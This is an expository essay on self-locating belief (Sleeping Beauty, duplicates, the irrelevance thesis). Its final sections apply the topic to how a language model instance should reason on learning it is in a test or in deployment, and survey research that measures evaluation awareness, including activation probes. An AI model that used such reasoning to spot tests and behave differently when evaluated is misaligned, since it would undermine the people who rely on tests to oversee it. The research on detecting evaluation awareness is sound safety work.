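Wilhelm instead gives self-locating propositions chances, which can differ from one agent to another. For Beauty, the chance of heads is then 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday. He derives these chances from a prior judgment about which credences are rational, so he cannot use them to explain why 1/3 is rational, though he also proposes to define such chances through the best overall system of laws. He allows that for an amnesiac named Beth, "I am Beth" might have a chance of 3/4. If chances can depend on what someone has forgotten, it is less clear how they could guide credence independently. *Two-dimensional de se Chance Deference* (Gallow 2023) offers another principle for much the same two difficulties: contingent truths that one can know a priori, and agents who have lost track of the time.

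### Duplicates

Thomas thinks the most serious problem is that the universe may be so large that it contains exact or nearly exact duplicates of us and our surroundings. Ordinary evidence would then not be fully self-locating, however carefully we looked around. He imagines that the 100 quadrillion people who live if humanity lasts longer form a million widely separated groups, each of which duplicates the 100 billion who live if it dies out early. Everything I can observe then fits one person if humanity dies out early and a million people if it lasts. By Proportionality, I should be a million times as confident that humanity lasts as that it dies out early, even though the chances are equal and I may know my surroundings as far as telescopes can see.

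This is the preference for large worlds that, under the answer to the Doomsday argument, applied only to people who know almost nothing about themselves. Thomas accepts it, but adds that it doesn't affect most uses of chance, because the number of my duplicates rarely depends on how a coin lands, and when it doesn't, my credence in heads is still 1/2. But the number of duplicates does depend on which cosmological theory is true. It can also depend on an ordinary coin toss if someone uses the toss to decide how many copies to make. For example, a developer could toss a coin to decide whether to run a model once or many times on the same text.

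Equal credence for duplicates has a further consequence if most of them are deluded. Some cosmological theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, exist for a moment and have random experiences. If our best theory implies that most beings with my evidence are Boltzmann brains, then under Proportionality I cannot accept the theory and also think that I am probably an ordinary person. To avoid this, Dogramaci and colleagues explore giving deceived centres a smaller share of the prior than undeceived ones in the same world.

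Their main example shows how this would conflict with Thomas's principle. On Monday someone sits in a green room, then dies, and a fair coin toss determines who will exist on Tuesday. If the coin lands heads, that person sees a white room that looks green under green light, and if it lands tails, a room that really is green. Suppose a deceived centre gets a tenth of the usual share and we otherwise follow Self Indication. Someone who knows that it is Monday has a credence of 1/2 in heads, so she defers to the chance of a future toss. Someone who knows only that it is Tuesday has a credence of 1/11. Thomas's principle implies that both should have a credence of 1/2, because "it is Tuesday" also picks out exactly one centre in each world.

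So one can respect the chances of future events and still reject the equal treatment of duplicates, but Dogramaci and colleagues find that this has a serious drawback. Suppose someone knows that the wall in front of her will look red when she opens her eyes, and thinks there is a tiny chance that it is another colour and trick lighting will make it look red. If only the deceived centre gets a reduced share, her credence in trick lighting will fall as soon as she looks, even though she sees exactly what she expected. She could become more confident that the lighting is normal just by deciding to open her eyes.

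## Whether learning one's location should change beliefs about the world

Double halfers give heads a credence of 1/2 when Beauty wakes and keep it there when she learns that it is Monday. Their answer fits the general idea that evidence about where one is in the world doesn't bear on which world is actual, and so seemingly should not change beliefs about the world.

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, precisely states the irrelevance thesis, which he calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, and argues that it is false. According to the thesis, if everything an agent learns between two times is self-locating, her credence in every non-indexical proposition should be the same at both times. In terms of centred worlds, evidence that rules out some centres but no whole world should not move credence from one world to another.

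The thesis applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because what an agent learns includes what she can infer. A passenger on a long flight who finds out that it is 6 p.m. also learns that the flight lands after 6 p.m., a fact about the world that may reasonably make her more confident that the crew will serve dinner. The thesis applies to someone like a woman alone at home in the dark, with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. She can predict every experience of the next ten minutes, so as they pass she learns only what time it is. It would be odd if this changed her mind about who will win an election.

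### Three views of what Beauty learns

Elga's argument for 1/3 starts by supposing that Beauty learns it is Monday. The experimenters will wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could just as well toss it that night. If she knows that it is Monday and that nobody has tossed the coin yet, her credence in heads should presumably be 1/2, which makes "heads and Monday" as probable as "tails and Monday". If the coin lands tails, nothing in her evidence on waking favours Monday over Tuesday, so "tails and Tuesday" is equally probable too, and each of the three gets 1/3. On this view, waking is evidence for tails, and learning that it is Monday cancels that evidence.

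Lewis starts from Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday, which everyone agrees is 1/2. He holds that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, and that Beauty gets none when she wakes, because she learns only that today is Monday or Tuesday. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, and she assigns 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday awakening, and her credence in heads rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. If the coin has not yet been tossed, she is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads.

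Double halfers agree with Lewis that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and with Elga that it should be 1/2 after she learns it is Monday. Ordinary conditionalization can't give both answers. As Halpern points out, if "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" are equally probable and heads has probability 1/2, no probability is left for Tuesday. So double halfers use a different rule, such as Compartmentalized Conditionalization. Under this rule, learning that it is Monday doesn't change Beauty's credence in heads, because it rules out no possible world.

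| View | Credence in heads on waking | On learning that it is Monday | Consistent with the irrelevance thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 | No, it fails at both steps |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 | No, it fails at the second step |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

Lewis's defenders often appeal to something like the thesis, arguing that waking gives Beauty only self-locating evidence. But "today is Monday" is also self-locating evidence, and Lewis held that it should raise her credence in heads. Titelbaum notes that anyone who keeps the thesis has to keep her credence in heads at 1/2 throughout.

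### Why keep the two kinds of belief apart?

Halpern changes the numbers to show how far Elga's reasoning can go. In this version, the coin has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads, and Beauty wakes once if it does and 9,900 times if it lands tails. On Sunday she is nearly certain of heads, and she knows that she will wake whatever happens. When she wakes, Elga's reasoning makes her 99 per cent confident of tails.

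Meacham turns this into a sceptical argument. Suppose you have a tiny credence, say one in a million, that somebody is building one brain in a vat every second, each with experiences that match yours exactly. If extra centres raise the probability of a world, each new brain makes this hypothesis more probable. It would reach roughly even odds in twelve days, although nothing would have happened that you could notice. After that, you should become practically certain that the hypothesis is true and that you are one of the brains.

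Lewis's view has the opposite problem, because it makes a world less probable when that world loses centres. Meacham imagines a reliable enemy who tells you that at midnight she will create thousands of brains in your exact state and that at 1 a.m. she will begin to destroy them. Suppose she plans to make 9,999 brains and you are 99 per cent sure that she will do it. Your credence stays the same at midnight, but by the time all the brains would have been destroyed, the odds that she carried out her threat have fallen by a factor of 10,000, leaving you about 99 per cent sure that she did nothing.

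If the number of centres in a world has no bearing on its probability, neither problem arises. Meacham also supports his approach with a more ordinary case. Someone watching a clock has to replace all her centres every minute. If she updates a prior over centres, the rule does not connect the priors of the new centres with those of the old ones, so without a further principle her credence in a world could jump to any value as the minute passes. If she settles her credence in whole worlds first, it does not change, because the passing of the minute rules out no worlds.

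Meacham admits that his own view can also favour crowded worlds as evidence becomes more detailed. In his example, scientists in certain strange worlds are about to create a brain for each experience you might have in the next second, so those worlds become more probable whatever you experience. He replies that this happens only if we pick the strange worlds to match every outcome, and that people like us should not expect to be in such a position. This is a fair defence of his view against Elga's, but it relies on our intuitions being better about ordinary cases than about outlandish ones.

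### The coloured lights

A case adapted from the philosopher Ruth Weintraub challenges the thesis without vats or drugs. Three people, including you, sit in separate rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one room gets a red light and two get green lights. If tails, two rooms get red lights and one gets a green light. People are assigned to the rooms at random. You know all this, and you see that your light is red.

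It seems obvious that seeing red is some evidence for tails. Two people in three see red if the coin landed tails, and only one in three if it landed heads, so the odds should be 2 to 1 in favour of tails. But someone sees red however the coin lands. If that is all you have learned about the world, you have learned nothing new about it, and under the irrelevance thesis your credence in tails stays at 1/2.

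The case is awkward for the thesis because it doesn't depend on a preference for large populations. There are three people whichever way the coin lands. Self Indication and Self Sampling give different answers in many other cases, but here both assign tails a probability of 2/3.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that in any realistic version you know something about yourself that is not true of the other two. Suppose you are the oldest. "The oldest of the three sees red" has a probability of 1/3 on heads and 2/3 on tails. Because that sentence contains no "I", you can favour tails by 2 to 1 under the thesis. You have to stay at 1/2 only if you have no description that you know fits you alone. None of us has ever been in that position, so our confidence about what to believe in it may come from cases where we do have such a description.

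This explains the intuition quite well, but a small addition brings the problem back. Suppose that the three people really are indistinguishable, that the rooms have numbers on the outside, and that after seeing your red light you will learn your room number. If it is Room 1, you will learn that Room 1 has a red light, which favours tails by 2 to 1. The same is true of Room 2 and Room 3. So your credence in tails will go from 1/2 to 2/3 whichever number you hear. This change is predictable, like that of the person in the black room who is about to look at her coin. A defender has to say that learning the number justifies the change, even though any other number would have been equally good evidence for tails.

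### Titelbaum's substitution

Titelbaum turns the point about descriptions into a general method. Conditionalization goes wrong when an agent loses a certainty, as the woman with the calendar clock does at midnight, so he limits the rule to pairs of times between which the agent loses none. For other cases, he looks for a non-indexical substitute for each indexical sentence, one that the agent is certain has the same truth value. If she has a substitute for every indexical sentence at each of the two times, we can leave the indexical sentences out, apply the rule to the rest, and then put them back.

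In his example, Olga wakes to a clock blinking "6 a.m.". The blinking shows that it reset during the night, but she is sure that it is no more than a few hours wrong. She goes back to sleep and wakes again to find it blinking "2 p.m.". She can't work out how confident to be that it is now afternoon by conditionalizing on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because she was certain earlier that this was false. But when she wakes the second time, she is certain that "now" picks out the same time as "the second time Olga wakes". Her credence that it is now afternoon should therefore equal her earlier credence that her second awakening would be in the afternoon, given that the clock would then read 2 p.m., and this is plainly the right answer.

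The method gives a quick argument against the thesis if, as in Elga's version, the experimenters always tell Beauty what day it is before she goes back to sleep. She knows the day on both Sunday night and Monday night, so she has a substitute for "today" on both nights. Once we make the substitutions, she has learned nothing about the coin between the two nights, so her credence in heads should be the same on both. Between Monday morning and Monday night, "Today is Monday" does not change its truth value and she loses no certainties, so she can conditionalize on it when she learns it. This raises her credence in heads, because she cannot be awake on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. Her credence must therefore have been lower on Monday morning than on Monday night, and so lower than on Sunday night. The argument does not assume that Monday and Tuesday are equally probable or that her credence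 on Monday night should match the chance.

On Monday morning itself, Beauty has no substitute for "today". The memory drug matters only because it takes away the obvious one, "the first day I wake during the experiment". Titelbaum notes that a duplicate would do just as well as a drug. If the experimenters woke Beauty once and also woke a perfect copy of her in an identical room, she would have no substitute for "I". (For an instance of a language model, a unique session number in the text would supply one.)

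He then gives Beauty a substitute. In *Technicolor Beauty*, a friend on the experimental team rolls a fair die. If it comes up odd, he leaves red paper by her bed on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday, and if it comes up even, he swaps the colours. Beauty wakes and sees red. She can now replace "today" with "the red-paper day", and what she has learned about the world is that she is awake on that day. The probability of this is 1 if the coin landed tails, since she then wakes on both days. If it landed heads, she wakes only on Monday, which is the red-paper day half the time. Her credence in heads should therefore be

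(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Double halfers can accept this result, because Beauty now has non-indexical evidence, but they can deny that it has any bearing on the original case, where there is no paper. Titelbaum asks them to consider the moment after she wakes and before she sees the paper. Her credence in heads should be 1/3 on the supposition that she will see red, and also on the supposition that she will see blue. She is certain to see one or the other, so her credence should already be 1/3, and at that moment she is in the same position as the original Beauty.

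This argument has the same form as the one about room numbers, and double halfers must reject the same step. They must say that her credence in heads *on the supposition* that the paper is red can differ from the credence she should have when she *sees* that it is red. Halpern defends a distinction of this kind with the example of a man who thinks his wife is so much cleverer than he is that he would never find out if she were unfaithful. His credence that he will learn of her infidelity, given that she is unfaithful, is very low, but if he does learn of it, he can be certain that he has. Halpern argues that, similarly, Beauty's credence in heads given that it is Monday need not equal the credence she would have on learning that it is Monday. When he models an experiment in which she sometimes learns this, his approach gives heads 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday, and 2/3 on the supposition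 that it is Monday if she does not.

The husband's case works because he learns not only that his wife is unfaithful but also that she failed to hide it. Bostrom similarly suggests that on Monday night Beauty has learned both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so. Titelbaum answers that if she was certain all along that someone would tell her the day, the fact that she was told adds only that some time has passed. The same seems true of the coloured paper, since she knew she would see one colour or the other. Halpern's distinction is real, but it is harder to apply when the agent was certain to learn which possibility was true.

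The thirder's answer has a similar oddity, since on Sunday she can predict that her credence in heads will fall to 1/3 when she wakes. But she loses track of the day on waking, and it is not surprising if credences change strangely then. The double halfer's credence falls between waking and looking at a piece of paper, even though she doesn't lose track of anything in that time.

### Indifference among duplicates

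In the version with coloured paper, Titelbaum uses the die roll to get 1/3, so he does not need to assume that Beauty should divide her credence equally between the two tails awakenings. Where there is no die, many philosophers appeal to a principle of indifference. Elga defended one with the case of Dr Evil, who receives a credible message that someone has made a duplicate of him. The duplicate is in exactly the same subjective state and has received the same message. The duplicate will be tortured unless he does what Dr Evil would do to surrender. Elga argues that Dr Evil's credence that he is Dr Evil should be 1/2, which gives him a good reason to surrender.

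The argument uses a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. In the first story, experimenters put Al and his duplicate to sleep, toss the coin and wake them both. In the second, they wake only one of them, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, and they tell him this. The person who wakes in the second story should have a credence of 10 per cent in heads. Elga infers that someone who wakes in the first story should also have a credence of 10 per cent in heads, on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. If a is his credence that he is Al, and the coin has no bearing on who he is, then

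0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

Brian Weatherson objected in 2005 that principles of this kind confuse risk, where the odds are known, with uncertainty, where they are not. Someone who bets on a fair coin faces risk, but Dr Evil has no odds to go on. Having no reason to favour either answer doesn't give him a reason to treat them as equally likely, and he might reasonably have an attitude that no single number represents. This objection works best against someone who simply asserts the principle. But Elga derives the number from a coin with known odds, so a critic has to find a faulty step in the derivation.

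In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) discusses two more recent arguments by David Builes for a principle close to Elga's. The first is that the usual reasons for preferring a hypothesis, such as simplicity or explanatory power, can't favour one duplicate's position over another's in the same world. The second is that if Dr Evil is more confident that he is the original than the duplicate, his duplicate will reason identically and be just as confident that he himself is the original. They would then disagree about which of them is where, despite having the same evidence and standards.

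Some people who work on these questions give duplicates unequal credence. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Some defenders of this interpretation hold that an observer's credence in being in a given branch should depend on a physical quantity attached to that branch. Dogramaci and colleagues consider giving deceived observers less than an equal share of credence.

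### Pure and superficial self-location

Adlam thinks this debate has no answer because it conflates two kinds of ignorance. Suppose I wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is. This looks like self-locating uncertainty, but on any given morning there is only one time at which I wake in each possible world. If I find that it is seven o'clock, I learn that a certain person slept until seven, a fact that anyone else could also have wondered about. Adlam calls this uncertainty *superficially* self-locating because the centres that might be mine all belong to different worlds. Uncertainty is *purely* self-locating when the possible centres all belong to the same world, as with Dr Evil and his duplicate.

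A small change can turn pure uncertainty into superficial uncertainty. Suppose that someone destroys your body and makes two identical copies of you, one with blue hair and one with green hair, and specifies in advance which copy will be where. Before either copy looks in a mirror, her uncertainty about her hair color is pure. Now suppose that one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, but the copies don't know which. The copy with sore eyes is now wondering whether the copy with sore eyes has blue hair, which is a question about the world, so her uncertainty is superficial.

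The distinction matters because it affects what can justify a credence. Biological processes determined when I woke up, and I can base my credences on what I know about them. But nothing determined which duplicate I would be, because no soul existed beforehand to be placed in one body or the other. Once all the facts about both bodies are known, there is no further fact about a physical process for my credence to match.

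Adlam rejects the principle of indifference for duplicates. An analogous principle for ordinary outcomes gives different results depending on how we divide up the possibilities. For a die roll, we could give "one" and "not one" a probability of 1/2 each. We instead choose six equal outcomes because neither the die nor the way people throw it favors any face, and we can check this choice by rolling the die. Duplicates involve no comparable random process, so we can't check a choice in this way. We could assign equal probability to each person or, if the copies differed in weight, to each kilogram, and Adlam sees no fact that makes one choice right. She concludes that any assignment of pure self-locating credences is rational as long as it obeys the laws of probability. She argues that in bets, such credences only reflect how much the agent cares about each duplicate's winnings.

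Adlam replies to Builes that our reasons happen to favour every face of a die equally, whereas there could not be a reason to favour one duplicate over another, so nothing constrains the credences at all. She adds that unless we assume there is one rational answer, the disagreement between twins does not show that one of them is irrational. She blocks Elga's derivation at the step from the second story to the first. When the experimenters wake only one man, he has one live centre in each world, so his uncertainty is superficial and the chance of the coin fixes his credence. When they wake both, his uncertainty is partly pure. Adlam denies that the credence he would have *on learning* the extra information must equal his credence *on the supposition* of it, since only the first has a fixed value.

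Double halfers have to reject the same step to resist Titelbaum, and rejecting it here has a very implausible consequence. Suppose I know that I am one of a thousand people with exactly the same experiences, and that only one of us is a simulation. Most of us would say that I should be nearly certain that I am not the simulation. On Adlam's view, I may be as confident as I like that I am. She points out that if none of the thousand were simulations, my certainty could rest on the claim that experiences like mine are incompatible with being a simulation. That claim is false once one of the thousand is a simulation, so adding one removes this basis for my certainty instead of slightly weakening it. But a person in this position wants to know whether she herself is a simulation, and it is surprising that she could rationally have any credence from 0 to 1 when she knows that 999 of the thousand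 are not.

If Adlam is right, the irrelevance thesis is false for superficial self-locating information and true for pure self-locating information. For example, when I see that it is seven o'clock, I may revise my beliefs about my health, because I have learned how long someone slept. Her first argument for the second claim is that I can't learn which world I am in from information about which centre I occupy within it. She concedes that this is too simple, since in practice we are also unsure which world we are in, and information such as "I am the original" rules out a centre in each of several worlds.

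Adlam's better argument is that arbitrary credences should not affect ones that are not arbitrary. Suppose that on waking Beauty gives heads 1/2, and that q is her credence that it is Monday if the coin landed tails. If she conditionalizes on its being Monday, her credence in heads becomes 1/(1 + q). Lewis set q at 1/2 and got 2/3. But if Beauty may choose any q, she can end up with any credence in heads from 1/2 to 1, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with the coin. On Elga's approach, heads must have 1/2 on Monday, so it is her credence on waking that depends on q. That credence is q/(1 + q), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. To keep q from affecting her credence in heads, Beauty has to settle her credence in worlds first and leave it unchanged when she learns the day. Adlam therefore favours the double halfers' answer, though she largely sets aside mixed cases like Beauty's.

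This is the best motive anyone has offered for the thesis, because it explains why an agent should keep the two kinds of belief apart instead of just pointing to bad results when she doesn't. But it depends entirely on the claim that q is free. If Titelbaum's argument works, q must be 1/2, because it would be 1/2 if a die with no bearing on the coin were used, and seeing one colour of paper or the other should make no difference. The coloured lights raise the same difficulty for Adlam. If I know that I am the oldest of the three, my uncertainty about my light is superficial, a physical process settled which light I got, and red is evidence for tails. But if I know no description that fits only me, red is not evidence under the rule she recommends.

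## What an AI system learns about the world when it learns that it is in a test or in deployment

An instance of a language model that finds out it is in a test learns where it is, and it may also learn something about the world. Tests often go together with facts about the world, and "this is a test" is then evidence for those facts, just as dark clouds are evidence of rain. Every rule for self-locating evidence allows for this. The rules of thirders, halfers and double halfers disagree only when this discovery bears on the world through the number of instances in tests.

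### A message about a failing plant

Suppose an instance receives a message reporting that a water-treatment plant called Eastfield is failing. In real sessions, 90 per cent of such messages are true. Evaluators also write such messages for tests, about incidents they have invented. Of all sessions with such a message, 10 per cent are tests. The instance knows all this but can't tell which kind of session it is in.

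The system's credence that this is a test should be 0.1. This is an ordinary inference from a known frequency to a credence, like that of a doctor who knows only that one in ten patients with a certain rash has measles. Elga used the case of Dr Evil to defend a principle of indifference, which *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) quotes as "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Strictly, that principle does not justify the 0.1, because it covers only instances with the same evidence, and most of the other sessions contain different text.

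The message is true with probability 0.9 if the session is real and practically never if it is a test, so

cr(Eastfield is failing) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

The instance's credence should rise to 0.9 if it learns that it is in deployment and fall to about 0 if it learns that it is in a test. The second figure need not be exactly 0, because a real plant of that name might be failing when an evaluator makes up the story. An invented report is no evidence either way, so the instance should return to the credence it would have had without the message.

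All three rules give these figures if only one session contains this exact message and the number of sessions doesn't depend on whether the message is true. Each possible world then has only one centre that the instance could occupy, so the uncertainty is superficial in Adlam's sense. When the instance learns that it is in a test, it learns that somebody made up the message about Eastfield, which an outsider could also learn by reading the developer's log. A double halfer can therefore accept the change without giving up the irrelevance thesis.

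How far the credence should fall depends on how evaluators build their tests. If they replay a real session, the message was once a real message, and 90 per cent of such messages are true. An instance that learns it is in such a test should keep its credence at 0.9, although it may wonder whether the plant is failing now or failed some weeks ago. Other tests combine real messages with simulated tool results. OpenAI has warned that models can recognise even simulations based on anonymised real conversations if the simulated tool results are inconsistent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). An instance in such a simulation should still believe what the user wrote but not what the tools returned.

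### Light and heavy testing

Now suppose the developer has started ten instances today under one of two equally likely policies. Under light testing, two of the ten are in tests, and under heavy testing, eight are. An instance learns that it is in a test. How confident should it be that the developer tests heavily?

Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, the probability of heavy testing is still 1/2 if the system's whole evidence is "I am in a test", because some instance is in a test under either policy. Self Indication gives 0.8, because eight of the ten live centres are under heavy testing and two are under the other policy. Self Sampling also gives 0.8, because the share of instances in a test is 0.8 under heavy testing and 0.2 under the other policy. The case has the same structure as the coloured lights, where the two rules give the same answer because the population is fixed.

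*The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) points out that any account that settles credences in whole worlds first implies the irrelevance thesis, and so gives the same answer, 1/2. But this answer becomes hard to accept when the numbers are more extreme. Suppose there are a million instances, and one policy puts only one of them in a test while the other puts all but one in a test. On this approach, an instance that learns only that it is in a test should still regard the two policies as equally likely.

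Developers usually run tests in addition to their work for customers, so the total number of sessions is not fixed. Suppose there are eight real sessions either way, and the developer adds two tests under light testing or eight under heavy testing. The table gives the credence in heavy testing for both set-ups.

| Set-up | Rule | Before learning which | After "I am in a test" | After "I am in deployment" |
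|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instances in all | Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten instances in all | Self Indication | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ten instances in all | Self Sampling | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Eight real sessions plus tests | Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eight real sessions plus tests | Self Indication | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
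| Eight real sessions plus tests | Self Sampling | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

With extra tests, heavy testing is more probable under Self Indication before the instance knows where it is, because it means sixteen instances instead of ten. Learning "I am in deployment" returns the probability of heavy testing to 1/2, which seems right, since the eight deployment sessions were going to take place anyway. Under Self Sampling, the probability starts at 1/2 and falls to 0.38 after the same evidence. Elga and Lewis disagree in the same way about Monday, which corresponds to deployment here.

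A real instance has a whole transcript as evidence, and this changes the answer that Compartmentalized Conditionalization gives. If each test in the ten-instance example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the exact text that this instance sees, the probability that some instance in a test sees that text is about 0.002 under light testing and 0.008 under heavy testing, so the credence in heavy testing rises to 0.8. As in Neal's examples, the detail in the evidence makes this probability roughly proportional to the number of instances that could have seen it.

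If every test starts from the same prompt, though, the credence in heavy testing stays at 1/2 until the instances begin to write. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the transcripts then begin to differ. Once an instance has written something that a run has a one-in-two chance of producing, its credence in heavy testing should be 0.57. The figure is 0.75 for text with a one-in-ten chance and 0.80 for text with a one-in-a-thousand chance. This is an odd way to learn how much testing a company does, since the text may have nothing to do with testing.

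### Beliefs that should not change

Most of a model's knowledge has nothing to do with where it is. Water boils at the same temperature in a test as in deployment, and 91 is 7 times 13 in both. For any hypothesis H of this kind,

cr(H | test) = cr(H | deployment) = cr(H),

so learning which session it is in gives the instance no reason to revise its credence in H. The model also acquired most of these beliefs in training, so they don't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the text in front of it.

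The source of a belief matters more here than its subject. If the instance's only evidence that two drugs interact is a document in the session, it should become less sure of the interaction on learning that an evaluator wrote the document, even though the belief is about chemistry. The same goes for a lemma it took from a supplied proof without checking, and for today's date, which an instance often knows only from a line in its context that an evaluator may have made up.

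Even in mathematics, someone who hasn't finished solving a problem can learn something from where it came from. A student who knows that a problem comes from an exam can reasonably expect it to have an answer, probably a tidy one, because of how examiners choose problems. Once she has a proof, this inference no longer matters, since the proof supports its conclusion wherever the problem came from.

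### When someone else chose the evidence

The strength of evidence depends on how a person came to have it. *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis* (2012) illustrates this with a woman who knows nothing of the outside world and finds herself in a room marked with the year of her birth. Either every room has that number or the rooms have many different four-digit numbers. If nothing connects rooms with their occupants, the match is 10,000 times more probable on the hypothesis that every room has that number. But suppose that people can survive only in rooms that match their year of birth. Then anyone alive to look will find a match on either hypothesis, so she learns nothing about the other rooms from the match.

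An evaluator can have the same effect by choosing which text an instance will see. In the plant example, the figure of 0.81 depended on the assumption that tests are a tenth of the sessions *with such a message*. Suppose instead that tests are a tenth of all sessions, and messages about failing plants arrive in one real session in 1,000 but in one test in 20. When the message arrives, the odds that this is a test are 0.1 × 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5.6 to 1. The credence that Eastfield is failing drops to about 0.14, even though real messages are as reliable as before.

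Further reports help less than they would if they came from independent sources. If the instance knew that the session was real, three more messages about Eastfield might make it practically certain of the failure. In a test, though, one evaluator may have written all four. As long as evaluators supply such confirmation about as often as real events do, the instance's credence in the failure can't rise above 0.9, its credence that it is in deployment. Searching and finding no other reports is also weak evidence. It counts against the failure in a real session, but in a test it may mean only that the evaluator didn't write any.

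### Whether models have beliefs of this kind

So far we have assumed that an instance has credences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose a way to check this. They infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it lets an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that more capable models are more predictable in this way.

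*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than human or animal beliefs do, and that models readily role-play when given a description of a situation. A model that reads "you are in a test" might come to believe it, or might only write as a character who believes it, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

### Asking models to recognise tests

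Evaluation awareness is a model's capacity to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to measure it systematically. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the study asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use.

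The usual score for such a task is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real session. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best model in Needham's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall, while a human baseline scored 0.92. On transcripts where a model works through a task with tools, the best score was 0.95.

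Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they had picked because they worked well for GPT-4.1, so some models may have done badly only because the wording didn't suit them. Li and colleagues instead wrote or collected 20 questions and searched for the best set of up to five for each model. They also found that every judging model rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like deployment than real sessions with other models. Which model took part in a session accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings.

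The researchers tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

These scores measure how well a model ranks transcripts, not whether its credences are right. A model could have a perfect AUROC while giving every test a probability of 0.98 and every real session a probability of 0.97. Li and colleagues chose the measure partly because a question that mentions evaluation may push a model towards answering "test", and an equal push on every transcript doesn't change the ranking. But an instance deciding what to believe about Eastfield needs the probability that it is in a test, and there are signs that models set this too high. When six models judged real coding sessions,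 they answered "test" 41 per cent of the time for sessions with Claude Opus 4.5, 53 per cent for GPT sessions and 60 per cent for Gemini sessions.

A prompt in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) comes closer to asking for a credence. It asks for the probability that a transcript is from deployment, to at least seven decimal places, and warns the model not to default to habitual values such as 0.5 or 0.9. The warning suggests that models do default to such values, which would make the extra decimal places less informative than they look.

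A model's answer can also depend on exactly what it is asked. On two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for an interaction, but did so more than 89 per cent of the time when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. These answers need not contradict each other, because an evaluator may draw a test from real work. But they make it harder to sum up the model's opinion in one number, as Smolin and Wilder's method would require.

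The questions are also not really self-locating, because a model that reads a transcript and says whether "the above conversation" was a test is judging one particular conversation, as an outsider could. The model might say that the conversation was real and also think, correctly, that it is being tested itself, because someone is quizzing it about transcripts. Similarly, Perry's shopper knew a good deal about the man with the torn sack before he knew that he was that man. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, and add that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

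### Looking for the distinction inside the model

Asking a model about testing may itself suggest a test, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked at activations, the numbers that a model computes in each of its layers as it processes text. Their paper, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers. To build a linear probe, they averaged the activations separately for examples of testing and examples of deployment, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations point that way.

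The researchers built 480 probes, one for each layer on each of six training sets. The best probe from each set had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83 on prompts with known labels. They continued with a probe from layer 23 that scored 0.816 and worked well on other data. For comparison, random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598.

The chosen probe was built from examples containing the question of whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. A comparison probe trained on the difference between "yes" and "no" without that context scored 0.682. So more than half of the chosen probe's advantage over chance might come from something other than the idea of a test.

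Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37, 81, 94 and 100 per cent of the prompts in the respective sets as tests. This suggests that the model has information that separates most of these prompts from ordinary requests, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information or draws any conclusion from it.

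Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same method to test whether model size matters. They report results for 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training). They found that the probes' distance from chance grew with model size according to a power law, a regular curve that could be used to forecast results for larger models. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because these didn't follow the trend and may have been trained on test material.

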